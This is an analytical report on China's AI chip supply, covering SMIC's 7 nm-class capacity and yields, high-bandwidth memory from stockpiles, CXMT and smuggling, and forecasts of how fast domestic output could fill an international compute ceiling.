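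China could leave the chips out of its declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100e) but may miss smaller ones. Hiding 660,000 H100e below that size would take at least 66 sites, none large enough for a leading training run on its own. Leaving the chips out would also gain China little under the ceiling, since it would only add room that China probably could not fill. Keeping a secret reserve in case the agreement collapsed seems a more plausible motive.

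The two governments could avoid much of this with an amnesty in which China declared every chip and nobody asked where it came from. That would protect the existing stock but not future deliveries, because chips that inspectors track from the factory are much harder to divert.

Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 smuggled H100e reached China in 2025, more than half of what it expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Smuggling might decline even without an agreement, since the authorities have recently disrupted several major operations. But if it would otherwise have continued, ending it could make China's stock grow more slowly after an agreement than before, even with room for millions more H100e under the ceiling. Without relief from export controls, nearly all the chips to fill that room would have to come from Chinese factories.

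## Logic chips: SMIC's process, capacity and yield

Nearly all of China's advanced logic dies come from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry mass-producing "7 nm class" logic chips in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), such as 7 nm. A smaller number means that more transistors fit in the same area, but it no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Analysts call SMIC's successive 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. Cambricon's best chips use N+2, and Huawei's Ascend 950 uses N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, classes N+3 as a scaled version of the 7 nm technology,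 though some press reports describe it as a 5 nm process.

### How SMIC prints fine circuits without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. SMIC's DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. A single DUV exposure can print lines that repeat roughly every 80 nm. The finest wires in N+3 repeat every 32.5 nm, according to a SemiAnalysis teardown of the same phone processor (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*).

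SMIC gets from 80 nm to 32.5 nm by multiple patterning. The factory prints a line, coats its sides with a thin film and removes the line, leaving two walls of film in its place. This halves the spacing, and repeating the process quarters it, so lines printed 128 nm apart become features 32 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC quarters the spacing for its transistors and its lowest layer of wiring, and halves it for the next two layers. TSMC's N6, a process of about the same density, needs only halving on the wiring layers they measured.

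Every extra round adds coating and etching steps, and the factory needs more masks to cut the resulting lines to length. Each mask has to line up almost perfectly with the ones before it. The additional steps take more machine time and can introduce more defects.

JP Morgan estimates that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished, packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The estimate includes packaging, so multiple patterning probably explains only part of the difference. At that pace, a new production line in China would add nothing to the country's stock of compute for about its first eight months.

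### Transistor density

SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6 at 108 million. Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P, which fits about 224 million. SMIC needs about twice as much silicon for the same number of transistors as TSMC does on N3P, so it has to process more wafers to make the same amount of compute.

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's older N5, and that N+5 could reach 164 million. But N+4 would probably need quadruple patterning on more layers, and N+5 would require moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. They expect each step to cost more and leave less margin for error than the last. TSMC is also improving, and Epoch AI expects its density to stay roughly double SMIC's through 2030.

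Chips from these processes also use more electricity for the same work, which the H100e does not measure. In the phone processor, Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more work on 1 watt. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs and some from SMIC's process. Because China has ample electricity, the main effect would be higher running costs.

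### Yield

Some of the dies on every wafer do not work. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is:

yield = exp(−defect density × die area)

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and yield falls exponentially as die area grows. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm². If 70 percent of those dies work, there are about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies from the same factory would work. The table extends the calculation to Huawei's AI chips, using a standard formula for the number of dies that fit on a 300 mm wafer.

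| Die | Area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% | 460 | 320 |
| Ascend 950 (each of two dies) | 400 mm² | 35% | 140 | 50 |
| Ascend 910C (each of two dies) | 665 mm² | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Hypothetical single large die | 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 |

A wafer of 400 mm² dies is enough for 25 Ascend 950s. If Huawei had put the same circuits on a single 800 mm² die, a wafer would give only 8 chips. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank its dies when it began to rely more on SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* likewise suggests that smaller dies with advanced packaging would give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes.

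Huawei gains from using two smaller dies only because it can test them before packaging and discard the bad ones. If it paired untested 400 mm² dies, each with a 35 percent chance of working, both would work 12 percent of the time, which is the same as the yield of the single large die. But the two-die design has more parts to assemble, and a packaging failure destroys two working dies and their memory.

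SMIC does not publish its yields. Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20 percent for Cambricon's largest dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Morgan Stanley's 2025 estimate for SMIC's 7 nm process was about 30 percent, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*. A Korean press report reposted on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, cites anonymous sources and puts the expected yield of a 5 nm process at about 30 percent.

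These figures are hard to compare without knowing the die size each one refers to. If Morgan Stanley's 30 percent is for a die as large as the 910C's, the 950's smaller dies would yield 48 percent. If it is for a phone processor, the 950's dies would yield 3 percent, which is hard to believe for a chip Huawei is producing in the hundreds of thousands. Designers can also switch off the broken part of a die and sell the rest as a weaker chip, which the simple formula does not account for. So 35 percent is a reasonable working figure for the 950, but the true yield could easily be ten points higher or lower.

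Yield could also improve quickly as SMIC gains experience. Halving the defect density would raise the 950's yield from 35 to 59 percent, which would give two-thirds more chips from the same wafers.

### How many wafers SMIC can process

Chipmakers measure a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of silicon wafers it begins processing each month. SMIC avoids describing any of its plants as "advanced", according to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, so outsiders have to estimate how much of its capacity is 7 nm-class. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025), a SemiAnalysis forecast, gives a much higher figure than Nikkei Asia's sources. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* also reports an estimate from the bank UBS.

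| Estimate | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia | China's "relatively advanced" chips | Under 20,000 in early 2026, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| UBS | China, 22/28 nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 |

The UBS range includes older kinds of chip, so it fits better with Nikkei Asia's figure than with SemiAnalysis's. Those two figures may differ partly because Nikkei Asia's sources described output, while SemiAnalysis estimated capacity, which can be larger if some machines are idle. SMIC seems to have idle machines. Its co-CEO, Zhao Haijun, told investors in 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment early but might be unable to form production lines with it that year because it might not yet have bought the supporting equipment.

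China is unlikely to reach 100,000 wafers a month on time. It would have to add capacity for more than 80,000 a month within two years, whereas SMIC expected to add about 40,000 in 2026 across all its products, many of them older types of chip. *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Che and Baptista, 2026) reports that, in November 2026, the company said some of its equipment orders were taking more than 24 months to arrive. Nikkei Asia also reports a goal of adding another 500,000 wafers a month by 2030, which is more than SMIC's entire present capacity. TrendForce, a market research firm, puts that capacity at 1.059 million 8-inch wafers a month at the end of 2025, or about 470,000 of the 12-inch wafers that advanced chips use.

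SMIC's factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. But this figure covers all of SMIC's products, and the 7 nm-class lines are only about a tenth of the company, even by SemiAnalysis's estimate. Zhao attributed the previous quarter's surge in demand mainly to supporting chips for AI data centres, such as power-management parts.

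Other Chinese factories could add to SMIC's output. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and Patel and colleagues cite reports that Huawei's own factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. That apparently did not happen, since SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class chips in August. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may start mass-producing them sooner because SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to it. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government ordered this. If Hua Hong succeeds, measures against SMIC alone would do less to limit Chinese output.

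### The dies that TSMC made

The TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C came from a stockpile. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until US export controls cut it off in 2020. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around the controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in total.

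They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be two-die 910Cs. Those chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied both years' output, with some left over for packaging losses, so we can't use the number of finished chips to confirm how many dies SMIC made. SMIC did make Ascend dies in those years, and Patel and colleagues think that in 2025 it made more than Huawei had memory for.

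In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out within nine months. If they were right, the second half of 2026 is the first period in which Huawei has had to rely on SMIC for nearly all its new logic dies.

Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still gets network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies, which would leave more of SMIC's wafers for AI chips. If the US or Taiwan stopped this trade, SMIC would probably have to make those parts.

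### Is logic still a bottleneck?

Patel and colleagues argue that SMIC has enough capacity and that high-bandwidth memory now limits Huawei's output. They write that 20,000 wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dies a month. That monthly figure must be a mistake, because 20,000 wafers have room for only about 1.6 million 910C dies, even if every die works. At the 18 percent yield in the table above, 20,000 wafers a month would produce about 3.4 million working dies a year, which would still be plenty.

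But SMIC also makes advanced chips other than Huawei's AI chips. The next table estimates how many wafers a month its main advanced products would have needed in 2026. The Ascend figures are Epoch AI's production estimates. The phone figure assumes 30 million processors, since Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. Cambricon's figure is its sales target, and the calculation assumes a 20 percent yield and one or two dies per chip, each as large as the 910C's.

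| Product | Chips in 2026 | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 1.07 million | 3,600 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.43 million | 5,100 |
| Huawei phone processors | 30 million | 7,800 |
| Cambricon AI chips | 0.5 million | 2,600 to 5,200 |
| **Total** | | **19,000 to 22,000** |

If SMIC can start 60,000 advanced wafers a month, as SemiAnalysis forecast, these products would use about a third of its capacity and logic chips would not be a bottleneck. If Nikkei Asia's figure of under 20,000 is right, they would use all of that capacity, and SMIC could make more AI chips only by making fewer phone processors. The wafer total for these products is a rough estimate, and it would be somewhat lower if Huawei used leftover TSMC dies in its 910Cs.

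Reports from 2026 suggest that capacity is tight. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design, and Nikkei Asia calls the shortage of advanced capacity a key bottleneck. It also reports that Chinese officials help decide how much capacity each chip designer gets, and that Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit. This may explain why the sources disagree. SemiAnalysis studied Huawei, which runs short of memory before it runs short of logic dies, but a smaller designer might have trouble getting wafers at all.

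China could free some capacity by making fewer phone processors. Making 10 million of them a year takes about 2,600 wafers a month, enough for roughly 780,000 Ascend 950s a year. Patel and colleagues see little strategic reason for Huawei to keep making phone chips at SMIC, since Oppo and Xiaomi can still get theirs from TSMC. But phone processors are more profitable because they are small and yield well, and Huawei would have to give up a successful business.

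As a rule of thumb, 10,000 wafers a month would provide the logic for about 3 million Ascend 950s a year, or 1.5 million H100e, before packaging losses. Logic could therefore become a tighter limit than memory as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI notes that SMIC's wafer output could also become the bottleneck if Huawei responded to the memory shortage by putting more logic and less memory in each chip.

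### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's long-term plan to compensate for SMIC's low density is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two dies sit face to face, joined so closely by thousands of copper pads that they can work as one circuit. Some signals cross between the layers instead of travelling along the die, which saves time and power. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone processor, from 2026, has 54 percent more transistors per unit of area than its predecessor and uses 41 percent less power. Its AI chips are due to use stacking in 2030, with the Ascend 990.

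Huawei measures transistor density by the area the finished stack covers, so a second layer can nearly double the figure without any improvement in SMIC's process. By this measure, Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner convert that target to 295 million transistors per square millimetre, and calculate that an AMD chip due in 2026 reaches 460 million by the same measure.

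Chip stacking would do little to help China reach a compute ceiling sooner. A stacked chip has more compute but uses twice as much silicon, so the compute from each wafer rises only if the chips also run faster. The first stacked phone processor had a 13 percent higher peak speed.

Stacking would also reduce yield if the factory bonded untested dies. Epoch AI calculates that half of stacks made from phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1 percent of those made from 800 mm² dies. With dies the size of the 950's, 12 percent would work. Testing the dies first would avoid most of this loss, although some stacks would still fail during bonding. Stacks are also harder to cool, and large AI chips produce hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 watts for a phone processor.

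China has experienced packaging companies, and its memory maker YMTC already bonds memory dies this way. US export controls also don't cover most of the machines needed for a two-layer stack.

### China's own lithography machines

A Chinese EUV machine would let SMIC replace several DUV steps with one exposure, but no Chinese company has a complete machine ready for production. The recent announcements concern only the light source, one part of the machine. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that a Chinese start-up demonstrated a 15-watt prototype in October 2026 and describes it as still years from viability. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all commercial EUV machines, uses sources that produce several hundred watts. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, which would make the machine slow and expensive for production.

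In November, EUVIC Optics, a Chinese developer of EUV light sources, raised about $7 million. Its founder says its prototype can already help inspect chips for defects and develop light-sensitive coatings, according to the Russian news report *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Printing chips would also require precise mirrors and machinery that moves the wafer with almost no error. Jo (2026) is also cautious in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese-made advanced lithography machines probably won't be ready until after 2030.

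Chinese DUV machines may matter sooner. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC needs for 7 nm-class chips, and is moving towards limited commercial use. If the machines prove accurate and reliable enough for multiple patterning, China could add 7 nm-class capacity with fewer foreign machines. They would not make the chips any denser, though, and China would probably have to rely on DUV for nearly all of its domestic output during a five-year agreement beginning in 2027.

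## High-bandwidth memory: stockpile, domestic output and substitutes

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been scarcer than logic dies, and Epoch AI assumes that HBM supply will limit Huawei's output through 2028. The Chinese government apparently sees the same problem, since it has asked the US to relax its controls on HBM.

The 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 get their memory from several sources.

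| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of foreign HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |
| Slower memory that is probably not HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |

Only 16 percent of these chips would contain Chinese HBM. The stockpile is nearly gone, so China's ability to use the room under a compute ceiling depends on how fast its own HBM production grows and how well slower memory can replace HBM.

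### How manufacturers make HBM

An HBM stack today usually has 8 to 16 memory dies on top of a base die, which passes signals between the stack and the rest of the chip. The memory dies are a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. The manufacturer prints the DRAM circuits on a wafer, etches holes 3 to 5 micrometres wide into the silicon and fills them with metal so signals can travel vertically between dies. It then glues the wafer to a support, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres thick and cuts out the dies. It tests the dies and bonds the good ones into a stack.

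Samsung and Micron bond the dies in an HBM stack one at a time. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. This method is faster and carries heat away better, but thin dies are more likely to warp. Zakaria (2025) reports in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is adopting SK Hynix's method. SK Hynix has an exclusive deal for its compound, so CXMT will probably have to develop one with a Chinese supplier, which Zakaria expects to take years.

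One bad bond can ruin a whole stack, so losses compound with each layer:

share of stacks that work = (share of layers that bond successfully)^(number of layers)

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study, estimates that about 35 percent of the DRAM dies CXMT makes for HBM are functional, and that about 70 percent of its eight-layer stacks survive assembly. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of about 25 percent. A 70 percent yield over eight layers means that each layer bonds successfully about 95.6 percent of the time. The table applies that rate to taller stacks.

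| Layers | Share of stacks that work | Working stacks from 1,000 good dies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | 88 |
| 12 | 59% | 49 |
| 16 | 49% | 31 |

Real losses in tall stacks are probably worse, because heat and warping also increase with height. If CXMT stacked untested dies, fewer than 1 in 4,000 eight-layer stacks would contain only good dies.

Huawei seems to have chosen shorter stacks for this reason. It lists the 950DT with either 144 GB or 96 GB of memory, both running at 4 terabytes per second. Epoch AI infers that the smaller version uses four eight-layer stacks instead of four twelve-layer ones, and expects Huawei to ship that version in 2026. Both versions would count as about 0.5 H100e under a ceiling, so Huawei could fill more of China's headroom with the same scarce memory dies by making the smaller one.

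### The foreign stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies acquired about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took full effect. Samsung, which had struggled to sell HBM to Western AI chip companies, supplied 11.4 million of those stacks. It shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline.

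An Ascend 910C needs eight 16 GB stacks, so 1 million stacks are enough for 125,000 chips, of which 87,500 would work at a packaging yield of 70 percent. Patel and colleagues' estimate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs does not account for packaging losses. At a 70 percent yield, the figure would be about 1.1 million.

Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 percent and that Huawei received 80 percent of the stockpile. Huawei's account then looks like this:

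| | 16 GB stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs (four stacks each) | −1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs (eight stacks each) | −6.1 million |
| **Left at the start of 2026** | **2.8 million** |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used some smuggled memory in 2025 and so saved part of the stockpile. If the packaging yield were 70 percent, Huawei would have used more stacks in the earlier chips and would get fewer chips from the rest, so the 280,000 would fall to about 150,000.

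Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. If a ceiling took effect in 2027, the chips made with that memory would already be part of China's starting stock and reduce its room under the ceiling. Any leftover stacks would be of limited use, since they are mostly HBM2E, an older type that doesn't fit the 950DT.

### What CXMT and XMC could produce

CXMT makes a great deal of DRAM but turns little of it into HBM. Wang and colleagues forecast its capacity at the end of each year:

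| End of year | All DRAM, wafers a month | HBM, wafers a month | HBM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

Epoch AI uses these HBM figures and assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's output in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others take more. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sends all of it to Huawei.

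Estimates of CXMT's output can differ widely even when they use the same wafer figures. A factory that starts 30,000 wafers a month processes 360,000 in a year. But Epoch AI assumes CXMT reaches that rate only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. If capacity grows steadily, about 100,000 wafers contribute to chips finished in 2026. Epoch AI says these two assumptions cut its 2026 estimate by a factor of four.

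Its forecast of 240,000 950DTs implies that CXMT supplies about 1.4 million 24 GB stacks, at an 80 percent packaging yield. Without the timing adjustments, the figure would be about 5.6 million, or 8.5 million if the same memory went into 16 GB stacks. A forecast of about 7 million CXMT stacks for 2026 would therefore fit SemiAnalysis's wafer figures only if CXMT had run at its December rate since January. The 1.4 million figure is more realistic. It also fits Patel and colleagues' September 2025 forecast of about 2 million stacks, which appears to refer to 16 GB stacks and so amounts to almost the same memory.

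CXMT could make much more HBM if it gave up other products. Epoch AI's figures imply about 14 stacks per wafer. If CXMT used half of its 350,000 wafers a month for HBM, it could make about 29 million stacks a year, enough for nearly 6 million 950DTs. Patel and colleagues similarly write that China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of CXMT's capacity. The logic dies for that many 950DTs would take about 20,000 advanced wafers a month, by the rule of thumb for SMIC.

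But CXMT has good commercial reasons not to do this. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a much higher profit margin. A global memory shortage gave CXMT an operating margin of about 70 percent in early 2026, almost entirely from ordinary DRAM. The prospectus for its stock market fundraising that year doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues already assume that the government will push CXMT towards HBM, so their forecast for 2028 partly depends on a political decision that Beijing has yet to carry through.

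CXMT would also need more equipment for drilling, stacking and bonding. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that it is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for at least $2.5 billion, with a target date of the end of 2026. Export controls hinder this part of the work less than they hinder lithography. Zakaria notes that the controls do not cover HBM bonding equipment, and that Chinese companies already offer machines for etching the vertical holes. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* names three that are developing tools to assemble the stacks.

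The controls would matter more for later generations of HBM. Zakaria expects CXMT to be able to make the DRAM for HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, without EUV machines, but thinks it will struggle to produce a competitive base die because the best ones use advanced logic processes. HBM4E would be harder still. These limits would reduce the performance of Chinese chips, but they would not directly slow progress towards a ceiling measured in H100e, which does not account for memory.

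### Production in late 2026

Chinese HBM has arrived more slowly than these forecasts suggest. Mujtaba reports in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT delayed its HBM3 to the second half of 2026. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip to the next generation, HBM3E.

CXMT has since sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned to begin limited production by the end of the year. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report, cites anonymous sources who put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One source said the samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production could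 follow in 2027.

XMC's contribution is even less certain. Since early 2024 it has been building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the line has produced anything, and it wrote in November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. If that is right, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 is probably too high, and much of that output will be delayed until 2027.

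The Ascend 950DT has nevertheless reached customers. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster built from these chips began operating in mid-November. Huawei calls the chip's memory HiZQ 2.0 and has not disclosed who makes it.

The cluster is too small to show whether China can make HBM in volume. It cost 1 billion yuan, and *Huawei-Aktie*, an article on the German finance site finanzen.net, puts the list price of a 950DT at about 250,000 yuan ($37,300). The cluster could therefore contain at most 4,000 chips, which would need about 16,000 stacks. A pilot line or smugglers could supply that many. A project in Inner Mongolia would be a better test, because DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs there. At an 80 percent packaging yield, those chips would need about 800,000 stacks, more than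 half of the 2026 output that Epoch AI's forecast implies for CXMT.

Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei raised the list price of the 950DT by about 60 percent in three months and blamed a global shortage of HBM. The price of the older 910C rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000 yuan during 2026. The price of the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, rose from about 60,000 to more than 80,000 yuan, so the substitute memory is getting expensive too.

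### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled HBM "highly uncertain and speculative". It starts from the published revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of supplying China, and treats any unusual increase as sales of restricted memory. It assumes that this memory sells for $15 per gigabyte and that 80 percent of it goes to Huawei. For 2026, this gives Huawei enough HBM for 80,000 950DTs, which works out to about $180 million of smuggled memory in total.

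This estimate depends heavily on the price. The Standard's sources say that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent only a third as much memory, enough for about 27,000 chips. But the estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out smugglers who don't publish accounts.

The two distributors traded non-functional chips with working HBM attached. Patel and colleagues believe this trade stopped in 2025 after SemiAnalysis exposed it. In June 2026, however, Wang and colleagues reported that Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 through foreign offices and partners in third countries. Some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules that do not count as finished AI chips, and Chinese firms remove the HBM and put it in their own chips.

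Smuggling could help Huawei through a bad year, but it is a poor way to get enough HBM to reach a large compute ceiling. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion, and calls smuggling on that scale implausible. The major suppliers can also sell all the HBM they make to legal customers, so they have less reason to risk breaking the controls.

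### Replacing HBM with slower memory

With the 950PR, Huawei can make AI chips without waiting for HBM. The chip has the same 128 GB of memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks the memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Its main evidence is a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

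It is uncertain whether the memory in Huawei's 950PR is true HBM. Huawei describes both of its in-house memory types as HBM, and Tom's Hardware lists 112 GB of HBM on a card that uses the 950PR. Epoch AI says CXMT may have designed a hybrid memory for Huawei. Either way, the published bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second is a better guide to the chip's performance than the name of its memory.

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt. The chip can process many of the prompt's tokens at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the model's parameters from memory. The next stage, decode, produces the answer one token at a time and needs the parameters again for every token. If the parameters take up 80 GB, a 950PR can read them 20 times a second and a 950DT 50 times. Each reading can serve many users, but the 950DT is still far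 better suited to decode.

Inspectors would count a 950PR as the same number of H100e as a 950DT, although the 950PR has only 40 percent of the memory bandwidth. If China filled its headroom with 950PRs, it could reach the ceiling with much less capacity to run models than the same number of 950DTs would provide.

The 950PR compares better with an H100. Two 950PRs equal about 1 H100e and together have almost as much bandwidth as one H100, so the H100e count overstates the 950PR's bandwidth only slightly. In 2025, Patel and colleagues judged LPDDR unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use, which seems too harsh if the 950PR performs to specification. However, the work would have to be spread over more chips, which would lose some time exchanging data.

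DeepSeek's own measurements, reported in TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, suggest how much the H100e count could understate the 950DT. The chip has 17 percent of the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GB200 but achieves about 30 percent of its decode speed. Memory bandwidth probably explains only part of this difference, because the 950DT also reaches about a third of the GB200's speed in prefill, where bandwidth matters less. DeepSeek had put considerable effort into adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and no independent group appears to have repeated the tests.

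Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make more than twice as many 950PRs as 950DTs in 2026. An AI company with too few 950DTs would have to run decode on 950PRs or older chips, or leave some of its prefill capacity idle.

A government that mainly wanted to reach the ceiling would still find the 950PR attractive. If a CXMT wafer of ordinary DRAM holds about 1,000 GB, three times what Epoch AI's figures imply for HBM, making 3 million 950PRs a year would take about 32,000 DRAM wafers a month before packaging losses. That is less than a tenth of CXMT's capacity at the end of 2026. The logic dies would take about 10,000 of SMIC's advanced wafers a month, which SMIC could supply comfortably if SemiAnalysis's estimate of its capacity is right, but not if Nikkei Asia's is.

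Huawei's published roadmap through 2029 shows no plan to use slower memory in later chips. Epoch AI notes that a severe enough shortage could change this, and a ceiling that counted only arithmetic speed would give Huawei another reason to switch to slower memory.

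## How long domestic output would take to fill a ceiling

Without relief from export controls, how long China would take to fill a ceiling depends mostly on how many AI chips its own factories make. Most forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output fall between about 0.16 million and 1.3 million H100e. Much of that spread comes from analysts' different assumptions about memory supply, and one forecast that leaves out the memory shortage is far higher.

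The forecasts also use different units. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by Adamson, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, forecasts output in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's 2026 testimony to a US Senate committee, quotes that forecast as 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents from Huawei in 2026. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports Huawei's own targets from anonymous sources, partly in dies. Only Epoch AI published its figures in H100e, so the table converts the others, counting an Ascend 910C as 0.77 H100e, a 950 as 0.5 and a B300 as 2.5. The B300 rate assumes that the chip equals a B200 in 8-bit arithmetic.

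| Forecast | Date | Huawei's output | H100e | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips in 2026 | 0.88 million | Foreign and Chinese memory |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Output in 2028 | About 1 million | Chinese HBM only |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Output in 2030 | 12 to 18 million | Very fast growth in Chinese HBM |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 1 million chips in 2026, 2 million in 2027 | 0.64 million, then 1 million | Growth from the top of the public estimates for 2025 |
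| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 2 million chips in 2026, 4 million in 2027 | 1.3 million, then 2 million | Double the median case |
| Adamson and colleagues | October 2025 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 | 0.16 to 0.40 million | Huawei's advanced chips only |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026 | 0.19 to 0.23 million | Chinese HBM only, no smuggling |
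| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | More than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 | More than 3.8 million | Enough HBM for every logic die |
| Huawei's targets, from Bloomberg | September 2025 | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a newer chip in 2026 | About 0.5 million | Includes dies already in stock |

Chip counts can overstate growth in computing power. In McGuire's median case, Huawei's output rises fivefold between 2025 and 2027, from 400,000 chips to 2 million, but it only triples when measured in H100e because each 950 does less arithmetic than a 910C.

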